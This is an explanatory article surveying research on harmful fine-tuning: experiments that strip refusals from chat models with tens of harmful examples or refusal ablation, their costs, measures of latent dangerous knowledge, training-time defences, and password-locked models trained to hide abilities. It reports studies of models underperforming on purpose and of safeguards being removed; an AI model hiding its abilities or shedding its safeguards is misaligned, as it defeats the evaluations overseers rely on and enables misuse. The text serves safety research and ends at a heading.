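# Harmful fine-tuning as evidence of latent dangerous capabilities in model weights

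## What harmful fine-tuning is supposed to show

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on examples of harmful behaviour, or with a reward for such behaviour. Researchers and developers use it to learn what a model could do for someone who had removed its restraints. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave 330 forbidden requests to Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse them. The model's answers received the worst score for harm in 0.3% of cases. After further training on 50 other harmful requests paired with obliging answers, the figure for the same 330 requests rose to 80.3%.

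Many researchers infer from results of this kind that the model's weights already contained the ability and that fine-tuning only made the model use it. They reason that fifty examples are too few to have taught the ability, since they are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words used in pretraining and cannot contain the answers to hundreds of other questions. People argue the same way about harmless abilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a case in which 1,000 worked examples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning, and finds it most natural to suppose that the pretrained weights already contained the ability. It also claims that no amount of later training can elicit a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. If taken literally, this is true by definition, because eliciting an ability means bringing out one that is already there.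 The substantive claim, that a thousand examples are too few to teach a model to reason, needs evidence.

The question matters in practice because anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, and some companies sell fine-tuning for models whose weights they do not release. A capability test that only prompts the model may miss capabilities it would show after fine-tuning, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

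### Weights, training and adapters

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how this computation runs, and Llama-2-7b has about seven billion of them. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of chemistry, law and programming. But it only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer.

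The developer then trains the base model to answer requests and adds safety training, which teaches it to refuse or avoid the harmful ones. One common method gives the model good answers to imitate. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. Some developers also make a helpful-only model, which they train to comply with requests and never train to refuse. This model is useful for comparison because, when it answers a dangerous question badly, unwillingness is unlikely to be the reason.

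Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. In the form that Qi and colleagues used, each example $i$ consists of some standing instructions $s_i$, a user's request $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model ought to give. If $\theta$ stands for the weights at the start, the training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

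$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning looks for a change to the weights that makes the desired answers as probable as possible. Safety training can take the same form, with refusals as the desired answers. The loss is calculated the same way whether the model could already produce an answer or had to learn it from scratch, so the procedure doesn't show which happened. A low loss doesn't prove much either, because networks of this size can fit almost any data, even examples with random labels, as Qi and colleagues point out. The model may simply have memorised the training examples. Its success on requests left out of the training is what needs explaining.

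Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a square table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapter is the product of two thin tables, one with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and the other with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, which is added to the original table. With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. But a model has many such tables, and a hundred adapters of this size contain more than six million numbers, which is ample room for whatever fifty examples contain. The small size of each adapter is therefore not further evidence that the training taught the model little.

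### Capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities from whether it has the propensity to apply them harmfully. Refusal is a matter of propensity, because it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. The jump from 0.3% to 80.3% is also, in the first instance, a change in propensity, because GPT-4 scored the answers by how badly they broke the developers' usage policies. An answer can break those policies without being any good, for example by giving forbidden instructions that would never work.

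Propensity is a poor guide to capability across models as well, so a model's good behaviour doesn't show that it lacks the skill to behave badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) plotted each model's score for unsafe tendencies against its rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a very high rating and a much lower propensity score than most of the models rated above it.

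As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests makes that assumption true. The model's refusals no longer protect anyone, so the danger depends on what it can do.

It is not obvious what it means for a model to have a capability that it does not use. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an account from the philosophy of human abilities, on which, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper uses "tried" in a thin sense. A model counts as trying to add if its answer changes with the numbers in the question but stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the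 question and is then asked for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without adding. On this account, RLHF makes the model try less often but mostly doesn't change whether it would succeed if it tried.

Fine-tuning raises a difficulty for this account. Harding and Sharadin admit that if safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to try, we would want to say the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They also identify a model by its architecture and weights, so for them fine-tuning produces a different model. What the new model does is only indirect evidence about the old one, and only if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. That condition seems right, but it is imprecise. By their own argument, tuning an existing model and training a new one from the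 old weights differ only in degree, so somewhere between fifty examples and a second pretraining run, the new model's behavior stops being evidence about the old one. They suggest using the fine-tuning budget to measure how hard an ability is to elicit, but leave the cut-off open.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally define three terms in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating French words into English, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. The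 capability is *hidden* from a given party, such as an auditor, if a reasonable prompt exists but that party does not know it. They cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which means those models possessed an ability that they did not exhibit with those users.

On these definitions it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since the prompt that would elicit it may be hard to find. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately limit "possess" to capabilities that prompts can elicit. They intend it to cover what a misaligned model could use, or what a customer could misuse by prompting a model on a company's servers. It leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that people with access to the weights, or to a fine-tuning service, could exploit. Those capabilities are the main concern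 when weights are released.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction but uses a stronger term, "absent", for abilities that a model needs explicit training to acquire. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it. Under these definitions, harmful fine-tuning could never uncover a latent ability that only fine-tuning reaches, because any such ability would count as absent. The argument from harmful fine-tuning therefore depends on a wider definition, in which a latent capability is one that the weights already support but that the model does not show under the prompts tried. However, nobody can tell from a transcript whether the weights already support an ability the model does not show, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable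 Predictors* that, before any training, a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one.

The dictionary example suggests a way to keep the wider sense from including too much, because a fine-tuning dataset can supply a capability just as a prompt can. Fine-tuning on a few dozen compliant answers about unrelated subjects is like asking the model to imitate a translator, since the answers don't teach the dangerous task. Training it on many technical papers about that task is more like giving it the dictionary, because the data then supplies the capability.

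### Three readings of a successful fine-tune

Suppose a model does badly at a dangerous task, someone fine-tunes it, and afterwards it does well. At least three things could explain the improvement.

- (a) Refused: the model could already do the task and declined to. The fine-tuning changed its propensity and nothing else.
- (b) Stored: the weights held the ability, but no known prompt reached it, so even a fully willing model would have failed.
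- (c) Taught: the fine-tuning data gave the model an ability or knowledge that it did not have.

Greenblatt and colleagues remark that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not necessarily clear whether it elicits hidden capabilities or re-introduces them; their own experiments avoid the doubt by hiding an ability on purpose. The answer affects who could do harm. A latent ability may take minimal data and computing power to bring out, Donoway and colleagues reason, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas an ability that someone must teach sets a higher and more predictable barrier. (A developer who only wants a worst-case estimate may not mind which reading is true, so long as attackers could get hold of the same data.)

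The readings make different predictions about four things that an experimenter can check.

| Observation | (a) Refused | (b) Stored | (c) Taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base or helpful-only model, without the harmful fine-tuning | Does the task well | Usually does it badly | Does it badly |
| Amount of data needed | A handful of examples, on almost any subject | Little, though good examples of the task may help | Enough to carry the missing knowledge; more keeps helping |
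| Held-out tasks that the data cannot teach | Rise to the helpful-only model's level | Rise | Stay about where they were |
| Same fine-tuning, after removing the subject from pretraining | Model complies but answers badly | Little or no gain | Most of the gain remains |

A helpful-only model is the cleanest check on refusal. If it does the task as well as the fine-tuned model, there is no further improvement for the training data to explain. If it does badly, refusal is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison cannot distinguish an ability that was already stored from one that fine-tuning taught. A base model's results are harder to interpret because it does not follow instructions, so a poor result may come from a clumsy prompt. The table includes the word "usually" because a later stage of training sometimes hides the ability, in which case the base model may do well.

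Testing a fine-tuned model on held-out tasks can distinguish an ability it already had from one it learned in fine-tuning, but only if the fine-tuning data couldn't have taught those tasks too, and often it could. Training on worked algebra answers, for example, may well improve a model's geometry. Separate facts make a stricter test, because a model can't infer one country's capital from another's.

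Removing the subject from pretraining comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the two models get the same fine-tuning and differ only in whether they read about the subject in pretraining. It is also expensive, since it requires pretraining a model twice. Even then, a model that never read about the subject may piece some of it together from related subjects, so if fine-tuning improves that model's performance, this does not prove that the fine-tuning data supplied everything.

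The usual inference rests on the amount of data, and it has some support. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed the fine-tuning of a language model on pairs of terms and identifier codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard medical vocabulary. The strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a pair was whether the pretrained model already held it in a form that deterministic decoding (always taking the most probable next token) did not reliably bring out. Pairs with high latent knowledge settled at around the fourth to eighth pass through the data, earlier than pairs with a moderate amount. Quick learning is therefore some evidence that the model already held the knowledge. But learning speed is a matter of degree, and because the training data contained the pairs, the experiment mixes uncovering existing knowledge with teaching it.

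A small fine-tuning dataset is also not enough, without other evidence, to show that a model learned nothing new. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for small artificial networks, that fine-tuning can recover a feature that pretraining never presented. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of the input, and does not depend on how many relevant features the network had already learned. Pretraining on related material leaves a structure in place, so the missing feature can take few examples to add. The theorem hardly shows that fifty examples could teach a chat model a dangerous skill, since a chat model is far more complex than a two-layer network and such a skill involves much more than one new feature.

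Donoway and colleagues add that a single example can eliminate many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a dataset. Suppose that a model can apply any of 1,024 rules and gives each an equal probability of being the right one for a task. An example that fits only one rule removes $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of uncertainty, and the model may go from almost always wrong to always right. The model could already apply the rule but learned from the data which rule to use, so neither "stored" nor "taught" describes the case well. Many real results may be similar mixtures. A dangerous task with several steps could easily include one that the model had refused, another that no prompt had elicited, and a third that it learned from the examples.

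## Experiments that remove refusals with small harmful datasets

In the autumn of 2023, four research groups showed within a few weeks of each other that fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset could remove refusals from the leading chat models at the time. Those models are now out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic design of measuring how often a model refuses, fine-tuning it on harmful examples, and measuring again.

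### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could train the Llama model directly because Meta had published its weights. OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they uploaded their examples to the company's fine-tuning service, which let them set only the number of passes through the data. They took 10, 50 or 100 harmful exchanges from a dataset that Anthropic had published, checked by hand that each was harmful, and made sure that none of them also appeared in the test.

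The 330 test requests cover 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, with 30 requests in each. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the usage policy, the request and a marking scheme. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. For comparison, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after each run.

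| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.3% | 1.8% → 87.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

(The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which Qi and colleagues also used in the test.)

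The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 and did nearly as much damage as a hundred examples. On Llama-2, training on ten examples updated the weights only five times, and fifty examples worked as well as a hundred. This early plateau fits better with a few examples breaking a general habit of refusing than with the examples teaching the models the content of the answers, since in that case more examples should have kept helping. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Later research on the network's internal workings has made this idea more precise.

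Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open models from five organisations on 100 examples. The models answered 0% to 25.5% of 200 forbidden questions before the training and 98.0% to 99.5% afterwards. The questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories absent from the training data. The training data was also entirely in English, yet Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese translation and 92.5% in French, up from less than 20% in both languages. A hundred English examples cannot have taught the model to write Chinese, so the training must have changed something general enough to affect subjects and languages that it did not cover.

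The largest open model in these experiments was Llama 2-Chat 70B. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) wrote a test of 783 harmful questions. The original model refused 744 of them (95%), and their fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). They withheld the training data and the exact method to prevent misuse, so the scale of the effort is known mainly from its cost, which was under $200 with a single GPU.

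In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) removed most refusals from GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They fine-tuned it on 340 examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as part of a testing effort with the company, and estimated that a repeat would cost less than $245. On 59 forbidden prompts, the share of answers they judged harmful rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The person who labelled the answers didn't know which model had written them.

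Zhan and colleagues got their training answers from an uncensored version of Llama-2-70B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, so on most subjects the data contained little that GPT-4 didn't already know. The data could train GPT-4 to answer harmful requests, but if GPT-4 then gave better answers than Llama-2 could, the extra quality had to come from GPT-4's own weights.

### Harmless data weakens refusals too

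Neither Alpaca nor Dolly is meant to teach anything harmful, yet a single pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on new material may make a model forget some of its earlier safety training. Alternatively, because helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, a dataset in which every request receives a helpful answer may push the model towards answering everything. The effect varied across the 11 categories of request. Both models became more likely to answer requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than the rest, perhaps because the original safety data covered those subjects less well.

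In this control, the models trained on Alpaca gave answers to forbidden requests that GPT-4 scored as maximally harmful. Those answers can't have come from harmful content in the fine-tuning data, so they must draw on latent abilities the models had learned earlier.

The Alpaca control accounts for only part of the effect. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate to 16.1%, while fine-tuning on fifty harmful examples raised it to 80.3%. The gap may arise because harmful examples directly contradict the safety training, while Alpaca only fails to reinforce it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the harmful examples taught the model new capabilities.

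When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. A hundred refusals are unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of fraud or malware, so they probably changed its propensity to comply with harmful requests. This makes it more plausible that the harmful examples had changed its propensity too.

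### Complying without being able

The 2023 studies barely measured whether the models' answers would help anyone do harm. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the share of forbidden questions that Falcon-7B-Instruct answered from 25.5% to 99.0%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, went from 26.0% to 26.3%. Guessing among the four options would earn 25%. The fine-tuned Falcon was about as compliant as any model in the study, but it could probably have given a criminal very little help.

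Many of the test requests don't require dangerous skill. Any fluent writer can produce a scam email or a hateful post, so a model needs no hidden expertise to do it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the four prompts that GPT-4 answered before fine-tuning asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising a multi-level marketing scam and payday loans. Lermen and colleagues criticize AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, for omitting many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons, while including 24 slight variations on one question about building a bomb.

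Refusals are hard to count accurately. Lermen and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal, and for their own test also had a person read all the answers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning in specialist fields, warns that phrase searches undercount refusals in fine-tuned models because their style has changed, which makes the loss of safety look worse than it is. A count can also be too high, because a model may open with a refusal and then give the forbidden answer anyway. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 32 requests to which a fine-tuned coding model was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal, and in 22 cases it went on to produce harmful content.

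Automatic graders also make mistakes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied both a refusal check and a trained harm classifier to 91,090 answers, and the two disagreed on 9,653 of them, or about 11%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that a classifier can flag broken or repetitive text as harmful. Errors of this size cannot explain a jump from 1.8% to 88.8%, but they could easily change which of two similar defences looks better.

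The 2023 studies therefore mostly support the modest conclusion that the models could already do what people asked but had been refusing. Lermen and colleagues provide some further evidence, reporting that the original Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35–55% of the AdvBench instructions when given a simple prompting trick, with no change to the weights. For much of the test, then, fine-tuning removed refusals that prompting could already easily get around.

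These experiments test models on requests they refused, not on tasks that a model fails even when it complies, so they don't show that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no prompt can.

Zhan and colleagues come closest to testing usefulness, because they counted an answer as harmful only if it gave useful information. They also tried 16 harder prompts. The fine-tuned model answered 10 outright and the other 6 after some preparatory conversation, while the original GPT-4 refused those 6 even after the same preparation. One of the 6 concerned an illegal weapon modification, and they report that the fine-tuned model gave detailed instructions for it, although open models struggle with the task. If the instructions are correct, GPT-4 already had knowledge that the fine-tuning data lacked. But this is a single case, and computer scientists may not be able to tell whether detailed instructions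 would work in practice.

### Measuring knowledge and willingness separately

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out to measure what a model knows separately from what it is willing to tell. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Ideally one would pose realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they estimate effective dangerous capability as a product:

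$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit takes as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability of being the first token of the model's reply, so it gets an answer even when the model was about to refuse.

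The compliance rate is measured on 283 open-ended dangerous questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyber attacks. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, determines whether the model complied.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran both measurements on Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards in several ways, including fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with good, compliant answers. They also used refusal ablation, which involves no training. In this method, researchers find a pattern in the network's internal activity that goes with refusing, then edit the weights so that the network can no longer produce it.

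Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with the dangerous questions from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for the original Llama models, except Llama-3.3-70B, which complied more often. Without the safeguards, the product grew with model size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

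A small calculation shows why the gap widens. Suppose that fine-tuning brought both the smallest and the largest Llama to 95% compliance. Their scores would be

$$0.55 \times 0.95 \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

Both models score near zero before fine-tuning, so the gap is roughly 0.5 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one. The large model's gap is wider entirely because its answers are more accurate, which reflects knowledge it has whether or not it refuses. A test that leaves the safeguards on misses this difference, because a larger model with more knowledge that refuses just as often scores about the same as a small one.

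The published measure probably understates how fast the danger grows with model size, because it gives credit for guessing. A model that knew nothing but answered every question would score 25%. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores zero lowers the smallest Llama's score from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%, so the largest scores twice as high as the smallest instead of about one and a half times as high.

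The accuracy figures are more informative than the gap about what fine-tuning uncovers. Dombrowski and colleagues could extract the knowledge from the original models before any harmful fine-tuning, and the 51 examples added almost nothing to it. The fine-tuning made the models willing to discuss such subjects in open answers, but it did not teach or unlock the facts. The accuracy figures are much better evidence than a refusal count because they measure the knowledge before and after training.

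However, the evidence is limited to knowledge that shows up in multiple-choice questions. Recognising the right option is easier than writing out a working procedure, and WMDP doesn't measure whether a willing model could write one. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two numbers overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as likely to be right about the questions it agrees to answer as about the rest.

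### What removing refusals costs

The early studies found little sign that fine-tuning made models less capable when it removed their refusals. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. In Yang and colleagues', Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1. Llama 2-Chat 70B gained a point on MMLU.

Some scores rose by more than that. Baichuan 2-7B-Chat improved from 35.7 to 43.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had suppressed this harmless ability and their harmful fine-tuning restored it. But the same model fell from 74.1 to 67.8 on a test of physical common sense. Since scores moved several points in both directions, the improvement may be noise or the result of a change in how the model formats its answers.

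Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that shows up in free-form answers. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the replies, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller drops for the larger models. Models modified by refusal ablation scored about the same as before.

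Tian and colleagues found something similar in programming. Their models that underwent harmful fine-tuning with a defence that preserved refusals scored on average about 10 percentage points higher on HumanEval, a test of writing working code, than those fine-tuned without it. Without the defence, harmful fine-tuning had probably damaged the models' coding as well as their refusals.

The product of accuracy and compliance doesn't account for this damage, so it somewhat overstates how useful a fine-tuned model is to a criminal. Correcting for the damage would narrow the gap at every model size, but most for the small models, so the gap would still widen with scale.

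Refusal ablation also shows that a model can stop refusing and still answer as well as before, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself. Clumsy fine-tuning gets less out of a model than its weights can support, and a developer who fine-tunes clumsily in a safety test will underestimate what a more careful attacker could achieve.

The opposite mistake is to search for the model with the highest harmfulness score without checking that it is still capable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that such a search can produce models that score as very harmful but have lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. Their grader, StrongREJECT, scores answers on how compliant, specific and convincing they are, so a wrong answer can still score highly. They therefore count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no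 more than 10% of its original value. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it checks general ability and doesn't measure dangerous ability directly.

### Newer models and training-time defences

Small harmful datasets still suppress refusals in newer open models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B on only ten harmful examples each, and all three models refused far less often afterwards. Gemma complied with more than 70% of harmful requests on each of the paper's three benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72–79%.

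Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then complied with 97–98% of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In one of the models, general harmful examples did more to break the refusal to write malicious code than examples about malicious code did. This result is much easier to explain if the training changes the model's willingness than if it teaches the subject.

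These were fairly small models, mostly from 2024. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and ran further tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each. On each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness while staying within the limit on lost ability. These scores are the worst case over many attempts, and some of the attacks alter the model's internal activity instead of training it. The results show that none of the 21 models resisted tampering that takes few resources, but they do not show that ten or fifty examples would have been enough for each.

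The public evidence is thinner for the largest open models. In April 2026, researchers released an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of the evaluation, reports that refusals fell from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, while core capabilities remained intact. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives the same cost. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figures need some caution, but they are consistent with the results for smaller models. OpenAI has trained its own open-weight gpt-oss models not to refuse, to estimate the worst that others could do with them.

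To defend against harmful fine-tuning, a developer can try to harden a model before release, a company that sells fine-tuning can add protections while a customer's training runs, and either can try to repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that only hardening before release protects published weights, because whoever downloads the weights controls everything that happens next.

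Hardening models against harmful fine-tuning has had little success so far. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened by different methods, and none withstood it. Developers of such defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* notes that several newer methods are claimed to improve on the established ones, but that their own papers show harmful fine-tuning can still defeat each of these newer methods.

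Companies that run the training themselves have better defenses. The simplest is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this, but their model still gave maximally harmful answers to 23.0% of requests, compared with 1.8% before any fine-tuning.

Tian and colleagues go further with SafeHold, a method that adds two terms to the training objective. Both use eight fixed safety examples that the provider chooses and the customer can't change. The first term keeps the model's probabilities for the opening token of its reply close to the original model's. The second trains it on complete refusals, so that it doesn't start by refusing and then comply. SafeHold cut the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and it beat five earlier defences by 24 to 71 points. The defended models refused only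 2.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

That is a large improvement for a fine-tuning service, though Tian and colleagues tested it on small coding models, and other researchers have not yet attacked it as thoroughly as they attacked the earlier defences. The method also preserves the model's refusals without removing the knowledge behind them. Someone who stole the weights could train the model without the two extra terms. So when a harmful fine-tune fails on a protected service, the failure reflects how well the protection works and is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

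## Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden ability

The experiments on refusals could not settle whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one, because nobody had a full list of what the models could already do. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding a known ability. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly under ordinary conditions, and keep a secret way to make it do the task well. They then fine-tune the model without using the secret and measure how much of the ability returns.

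### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments copied. They use a secret password, by default the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. Because this sentence contains no hint about any solution, a model that solves problems with the password and fails without it must already have the ability in its weights.

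They built and tested each locked model in three steps.

1. They trained a model of about seven billion parameters to be as good as possible at the task. They then trained a weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate its answers. Pythia-1B imitated them badly, but it at least attempted the task.
2. They went back to the model from which they had made the strong one and fine-tuned it to copy the strong answers when the password was present and the weak answers when it was absent.
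3. They fine-tuned this locked model on good answers, without the password, and tested it on new problems. Its score with the password served as the ceiling.

If $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer and $\pi$ a model's way of answering, the training data for the second step is

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\,y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

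Eighty percent of the weak examples contained another sentence where the password would go, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish. The model therefore had to learn the exact password instead of responding to any odd addition.

The first step also gives a rough check on whether fine-tuning could have taught the ability rather than unlocked it. For mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the weak model, Pythia-1B, on about 1,250 competition problems with answers from a much better model. It was still very bad at mathematics afterwards. A larger model would have learned more from the same data, so the comparison isn't exact. But if a handful of answers makes a locked model good at mathematics, it is very unlikely that those answers taught it the subject.

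### How much came back, task by task

Greenblatt and colleagues hid four abilities: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Locked model made from | Demonstrations used to unlock it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the ceiling, most of it often from one demonstration |
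| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the ceiling, most of it often from one demonstration |
| Code critiques | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference critiques | Quick improvement that stops well below the ceiling |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | The correct letters | Close to the ceiling after a few hundred demonstrations |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU probably needed more because a single-letter answer carries very little information (at most two bits with four options) and is easy to memorise. A worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, and the model can learn from each one what a competent answer looks like.

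The critique results show that fine-tuning can fall short even when the model has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong model on this task with reinforcement learning, and it wrote better critiques than a model could learn to write by imitating the reference critiques. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong model's critiques, it came very close to the ceiling. Fine-tuning on the reference critiques probably fell short because they were too unlike anything the locked model could easily write.

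Poor demonstrations had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, made the locked models better than Llama-7B but often left them far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the new model had been hiding some of its ability, fine-tuning on the old model's answers might have brought out only part of it.

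### Unlocking one subject by training on another

To test whether unlocking spreads to held-out subjects, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of the material and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the others completely. Training on one group of MMLU subjects usually raised performance on the others as much as training on a mixture did, though this varied by subject. They also locked one model on both code and mathematics, and demonstrations of either task helped unlock both.

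They then gave each subject its own password. The training data no longer described a single condition for answering well, so a model could have learned to answer well in biology while still answering badly in physics. Unlocking still spread from one subject to another about as well as before. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that truth in general may be more salient to a model than truth about biology. However, the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with, especially where the parts with different passwords were hard to tell apart, so the models had less to recover.

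### Training without good answers to imitate

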